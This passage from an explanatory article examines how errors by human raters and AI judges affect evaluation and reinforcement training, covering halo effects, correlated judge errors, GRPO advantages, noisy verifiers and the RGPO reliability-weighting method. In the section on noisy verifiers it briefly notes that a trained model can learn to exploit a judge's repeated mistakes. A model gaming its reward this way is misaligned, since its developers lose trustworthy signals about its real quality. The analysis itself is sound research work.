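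This is because the difference between two versions' scores for one essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, which gives an average over 20 essays a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. Such an average would clearly show a change of 133 points but might not show one of 19. Storing the old version's scores for the anchors in advance is also sensible, since a provider may withdraw the model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.

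### Separate marks that share one impression

Judges often give an answer separate marks for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and tone. If a judge's overall impression of the answer affects all of these marks, they will be more alike than they should be. Examination researchers call this a halo effect.

Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that judges had a somewhat stronger halo effect than trained raters. But the judges marked Portuguese essays on five criteria, while the trained raters marked English essays on different ones. When the judges marked the same English essays on the same criteria as the trained raters, no judge had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two raters. Sunkavalli decided on this second test after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

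The remedy, which is less uncertain, is to ask for each mark in a separate call. This roughly halved the halo effect across six cheaper judges and reduced it for five of the six, but it requires five calls per essay instead of one.

### Why several judges are not independent raters

A panel of different judges may cancel out individual errors. In Ayyagari's study, comparing different judges exposed problems that rerunning one judge had missed. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings matched 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held up with every judge that tested them.

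However, a panel cancels errors only if the judges make different ones. If their errors are correlated, the panel is worth fewer judges than it contains:

**effective number of judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)**

The effective number of judges is how many judges with unrelated errors would give an equally precise average. Ten judges count as ten if the correlation between their errors is 0, and as one if it is 1.

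*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models. The effective number of independent judges is therefore 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. All nine were right on 290 items, so if they chose the same wrong label each time they were all wrong, 15 per cent of their unanimous verdicts were mistakes. Some of the 51 gold labels could be wrong, which would make the judges look worse than they are. But about half of the errors on these items were wrong uses of the label "contradiction", which was correct for only a sixth of the 1,000 items. This suggests a shared tendency to overuse that label, as well as some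 difficult or mislabelled items.

Choosing more varied judges may help less than hoped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten openly available judges that chose between pairs of answers. The panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Using models from different families, different prompt styles or different training runs didn't eliminate the shared errors. On another dataset, judges from the same family shared noticeably more errors, but the ten together were still worth only about 3.4 independent judges.

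Ignoring this correlation makes results look more certain than they are. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs and their effective number is 3.5, treating the results as 1,000 independent votes would give a confidence interval only about 60 per cent as wide as it should be.

Tests of whether an AI judge can replace a person usually examine one judge at a time, so three judges could each pass and still make the same mistakes.

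Judges can also share severity. All eleven judges in Sunkavalli's study were harsher than the trained raters on all four sets of English essays. The average of the eleven judges' scores would be very stable but still about 19 per cent of the scale lower than the trained raters' scores. Anchor essays with human scores could correct that offset, but not a mistake that all the judges make about one particular essay.

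## What the measurements change in training

A rater's error harms training only if it changes which answers training favours. An AI judge can score every answer 100 points too low without harming training, but a one-point error in a single score can sometimes affect training as much as a large difference in quality.

### Which faults cancel out

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to one prompt and gives each a reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that GRPO then converts the rewards within each prompt to z-scores. An answer's z-score, called its advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer.

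If one rater scores the whole group, subtracting the average removes the rater's offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the spread. The noise relative to the spread remains, and on P's scale it is 0.71 for P and 2.0 for R. The table shows the advantages each rater's scores would produce.

| Rater and round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, either round | −1.16 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 1.16 |
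| Q, either round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, first round | −1.22 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| R, second round | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| S, either round | 1.16 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −1.16 |

P's one-point rise between rounds doesn't change its advantages, because it affected every answer equally. R's advantages do change between rounds, with B and C tied in one and far apart in the other. The model learns nothing from Q's scores. If P's ranking is correct, training on S's scores teaches the model to write worse answers.

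The cancellation fails when different raters score answers to the same prompt. Suppose that, in the first round, R scores A and C while P scores B and D. The rewards for A, B, C and D are then 6, 4, 7 and 8, and the advantages are −0.15, −1.32, 0.44 and 1.02. Training discourages B far more than A, although both raters prefer B on average. Mixing AI judges could be worse, because Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 219 points apart. That gap wouldn't matter if one judge scored the whole group.

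The spread of scores also matters if training doesn't divide by their standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. P's scores would then have four times as much influence as R's for the same differences in quality.

Choices have the same protection when one rater makes them, but not when a developer creates them by comparing scores from different raters. Answers scored by lenient raters would then win too often.

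### Ties, slips and personal tastes

If a rater gave nine in ten answers a 7 regardless of the prompt, all eight answers in a group would get a 7 about 43 per cent of the time, and the scores for those prompts would contribute nothing to training.

Like other z-scores, advantages can also magnify a small scoring error. If seven answers get a 7 and the eighth gets an 8 by mistake, the eighth has the same advantage as if it had got a 10. Averaging several raters' scores doesn't prevent this, since an answer that averages 7.1 when the other seven average 7 also gets that advantage.

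Personal tastes don't cancel out either. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films using Reddit threads in which several people had answered the same request. The existing method rewards a group of eight lists by comparing them with the films that one of these people named. The choice of person accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the advantages. In 55 per cent of comparisons, all eight lists got the same reward.

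The researchers instead gave credit for any film that anyone had named, which cut the share of ties to 12 per cent. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, training with this change needed only 25 to 53 per cent as many steps to match the existing method's score at 2,000 steps. When both methods ran until neither improved, the final scores were often close. Differences in taste therefore seem mainly to have slowed training, probably because different people's suggestions alternated.

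### Why random errors are the mild case

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed a random share of the choices in four public datasets and trained reward models on the results. They report that performance was unaffected until they had reversed 30 to 40 per cent of the choices.

"Unaffected" is too strong, because with 30 per cent of the preference labels reversed, the reward models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their peak accuracy. If the peak was 70 per cent, the worst result would be about 55 per cent, little better than guessing. The models are also old and had at most 7 billion parameters.

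Still, a calculation shows why reward models can remain accurate despite so many random errors. Suppose people choose the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of the choices are then reversed at random, that answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of the time. A reward model can still learn to score it higher, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

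The reward model's predictions do move towards 50 per cent, as Shen and colleagues found. In the example, the reward difference implied by the choices falls from 2.2 to 0.66. The effect is more serious for close pairs. A 60–40 preference becomes 54–46, which takes about six times as many choices to detect.

Unlike random errors, systematic errors can make the worse answer win on average. Suppose 30 per cent of the choices come from people who always pick the longer answer, and the rest come from careful raters who choose a better but shorter answer 60 per cent of the time. The better answer wins only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of the time. If the 30 per cent had chosen at random, it would have won 57 per cent of the time. Collecting more choices from the same mix of people wouldn't correct this bias, and optimisation would then produce longer answers.

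Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same distinction about raters under strain. If strain scatters their judgments independently around a stable preference, averaging reduces the effect. Averaging does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if the raters are independent.

### Random errors in rewards

For rewards that mark answers as simply right or wrong, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how a grader's errors affect GRPO. The difference between the average advantages of good and bad answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, where:

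**J = share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted**

If J is 0, the model learns nothing from training, and if J is negative, training makes the model worse. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, which is another reason to prefer balanced accuracy to plain accuracy when choosing a judge.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested random errors directly. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed.

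| Rewards during training | Best score afterwards | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct test results | 0.900 | 4 |
| All results reversed for 10% of groups | 0.891 | 6 |
| All results reversed for 10% of programs | 0.864 | 2 |

The model scored 0.487 before training. When the researchers reversed a whole group's results, that group pushed the model in exactly the wrong direction, but the other groups outweighed it. On average, the push in the right direction was 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 times as strong as without errors. Reversing one program's results also changes the average and standard deviation used to normalise the other programs' rewards, which may be why errors in individual programs did more harm than errors in whole groups. The difference is uncertain because there were only two runs.

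Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with an AI judge that predicted which tests each program would pass. In single runs, the best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. The judges differed in both how often they were wrong and what kinds of mistakes they made, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. An AI judge may also repeat a mistake until the model learns to exploit it. The researchers acknowledge that their random errors, which changed each time a problem came up again, don't represent such repeated mistakes.

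### A judge that steers repeated improvement

Training averages over many scores, but some systems act on each score separately. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) studied one such system, which doesn't involve training. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted a picture of a table into HTML. The same model then scored the result from 0 to 100, listed errors and wrote a new version, repeating these steps until there were eight versions. Kim measured each version's actual quality by comparing it with a reference table that the model never saw.

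To test repeatability, Kim had the judge score all eight versions of 39 tables three times at temperature 0. The three scores were identical for 68.6 per cent of versions. The same version or versions received the highest score all three times for only 41 per cent of tables, as a change in any of a table's eight scores can alter which version comes top.

On 476 financial tables, the judge also gave both versions the same score in 49 per cent of the pairs in which they differed. Choosing the highest-scoring version produced worse tables on average than always keeping the first version, whichever way Kim broke ties. On 272 tables from more varied documents, choosing by score helped slightly, achieving 20 to 28 per cent of the possible improvement.

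Two OpenAI judges gave far fewer ties on samples of the financial tables, but their rankings had almost no correlation with actual quality. Some of the mismatch arose because the judge often treated section labels that spanned the whole table as correct, while the reference tables put them in an ordinary cell.

### Dropping, weighting, correcting or rating again

A developer who finds a fault in a rater has four main options, and each suits different faults.

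| Response | Faults it suits | Faults it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the rater | Scores or choices that don't depend on the answers | Errors that the remaining raters share |
| Weight the rater | High noise relative to spread | Errors the rater makes every time |
| Correct the scores | Severity, spread or a confirmed misreading of the scale | Noise and personal views |
| Collect more ratings | Noise and, with new raters, personal views | Errors that all the raters share |

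Dropping a rater makes sense when their ratings contain almost no information, for instance because they guess or always pick the first answer. It doesn't make sense for R or for a rater who is merely severe.

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, OpenAI's researchers filtered workers by agreement in 2022, while Anthropic's researchers chose not to that year and banned only a few who supplied very poor data. Sometimes the item is at fault rather than the rater. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes excluding annotators whose consistency is too low and items on which most annotators are inconsistent.

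Weighting suits raters who are noisy but informative. When scores are averaged, the best weight for a rater is inversely proportional to the square of the rater's ratio of noise to spread, which is why P and R are weighted eight to one. GRPO's normalisation gives P's and R's advantages the same overall size, so a developer has to apply the weights afterwards.

When raters choose between two answers, a developer can estimate each rater's sensitivity. If the answers are nearly equal, a choice from a rater with a sensitivity of 2 carries four times as much information about the difference as one from a rater with a sensitivity of 1. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers methods that use such estimates to decide which annotator to ask next. Some of these methods let sensitivity vary with the type of prompt, so a lawyer's choices could get a high weight on tenancy law and an ordinary one on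 poetry.

Corrections matter when scores from different raters are averaged or used within the same group of answers. If a single rater scores every answer in a group, GRPO already removes that rater's severity and spread, so a developer can skip the anchor items.

If many raters fail on the same items, the instructions may be unclear, which is worth checking before collecting more ratings. Liu, Wang and colleagues mention updating the guidelines or retraining annotators before collecting the ratings again. This could correct a shared misunderstanding that averaging would preserve.

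### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these responses in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It assumes that each pair of answers has one true preference, which may be a tie.

RGPO first estimates the true preferences from everyone's votes. It then calculates how often each annotator gives each label when the estimated truth is A, B or a tie. Annotators who match the estimates more often get more influence over the next round of estimates, and the two steps repeat until the results settle. An annotator's reliability is how often their labels match the estimated truth, averaged across the three cases. RGPO then removes the pairs it considers ties and weights the rest in training by how much reliable annotators agree.

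The weights differ fairly little. With equally reliable annotators, a pair with a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, so the unanimous pair counts 1.7 times as much.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both now old models, using DPO and two related methods. They measured how often the trained models' answers beat a reference model's on two benchmarks that use AI judges. RGPO improved 32 of 36 results, and they mark 15 of these as statistically significant.

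RGPO's largest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. Llama's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 36.9 to 6.1 per cent after ordinary training on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, one of the related methods. With RGPO it fell only to 26.1 per cent, but the model would still have done better without this training.

A further test with Llama, DPO and MultiPref shows which part of the method helped. The AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for answer length.

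| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Equal votes, least confident choices removed | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Agreement weights, without reliability estimates | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Reliability estimates, without agreement weights | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Estimating reliability helped much more than weighting pairs by agreement. But the estimates increased the share of pairs treated as ties from 12 to 29 per cent, and training excludes ties. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing disputed pairs, not from identifying better annotators. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of disputed pairs while counting every vote equally.

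The HelpSteer2 results add to this doubt because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list instead, so everyone whose rating came third counted as the same annotator. The six positions had different scoring patterns, with reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. But these differences could come from how the dataset orders its annotations, and each position may include both careful and careless people. The gains on HelpSteer2 are therefore weak evidence that the method can find reliable individuals.

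In MultiPref, which identifies annotators, most of those with the lowest reliability had rated very few pairs. Dropping everyone below a fixed reliability cutoff would therefore partly penalize people for rating few pairs.

### When reliability means agreeing with the majority

The main objection to weighting by agreement is that it can suppress minority preferences. Suppose 80 raters prefer brief answers and 20 prefer thorough ones, and all 100 are perfectly consistent. RGPO would rate the 20 as less reliable. If they opposed the majority on every pair, it would treat them like S and count their votes for a thorough answer as evidence for the brief one. Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary, not necessarily an objectively correct answer, but the calculation still treats departures from it as errors.

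One answer is to weight raters by their consistency on repeated items or their accuracy on factual gold items, instead of by their agreement with other raters. All 100 raters would then keep equal weight. The minority would still be outvoted, though, because a reward model trained on everyone's choices would favour brief answers.

Another approach is to stop combining the groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite "jury learning", which keeps dissenting annotators' views separate, and a study in which models that preserved individual views could outperform majority votes on subjective tasks. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that adapt to a person or a group. These models need more ratings from each person or group. With too few, a personal reward model may treat noise in someone's ratings as a preference.

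How to treat raters who disagree also depends on what the developer wants from them. If raters are supposed to apply the developer's standard, it is reasonable to retrain or drop those who disagree with it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts this role with one in which raters provide evidence of their own. In that case, removing dissenters removes some of the evidence. Reliability measurements also can't determine whose preferences to estimate. Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide whether they want to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or an individual's.

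### Does screening raters improve the model?

Researchers don't yet know whether screening raters for repeatability or discrimination produces a better model. In 2025, Liu, Cai and colleagues wrote that the link between annotation quality and the finished model's performance was unclear. Huang and colleagues have since provided some evidence on reliability estimated from agreement, but their method doesn't use repeated ratings. Filtering PluriHarms annotators changed some majority labels, but that doesn't show whether a model trained on the new labels would be better.

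A direct test of screening raters would include repeated items in the original data collection. Researchers could then train one set of models on everyone's ratings, another without the least repeatable fifth of raters, and a third without a randomly chosen fifth. The third set is needed because removing raters also removes data, which could hide a benefit from screening. Each set would need several training runs because results can vary between runs.

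People who hadn't supplied training ratings would judge the finished models' answers. The researchers should report the results separately for groups with different preferences, because screening could improve the average result while making answers worse for people whose views it removed.
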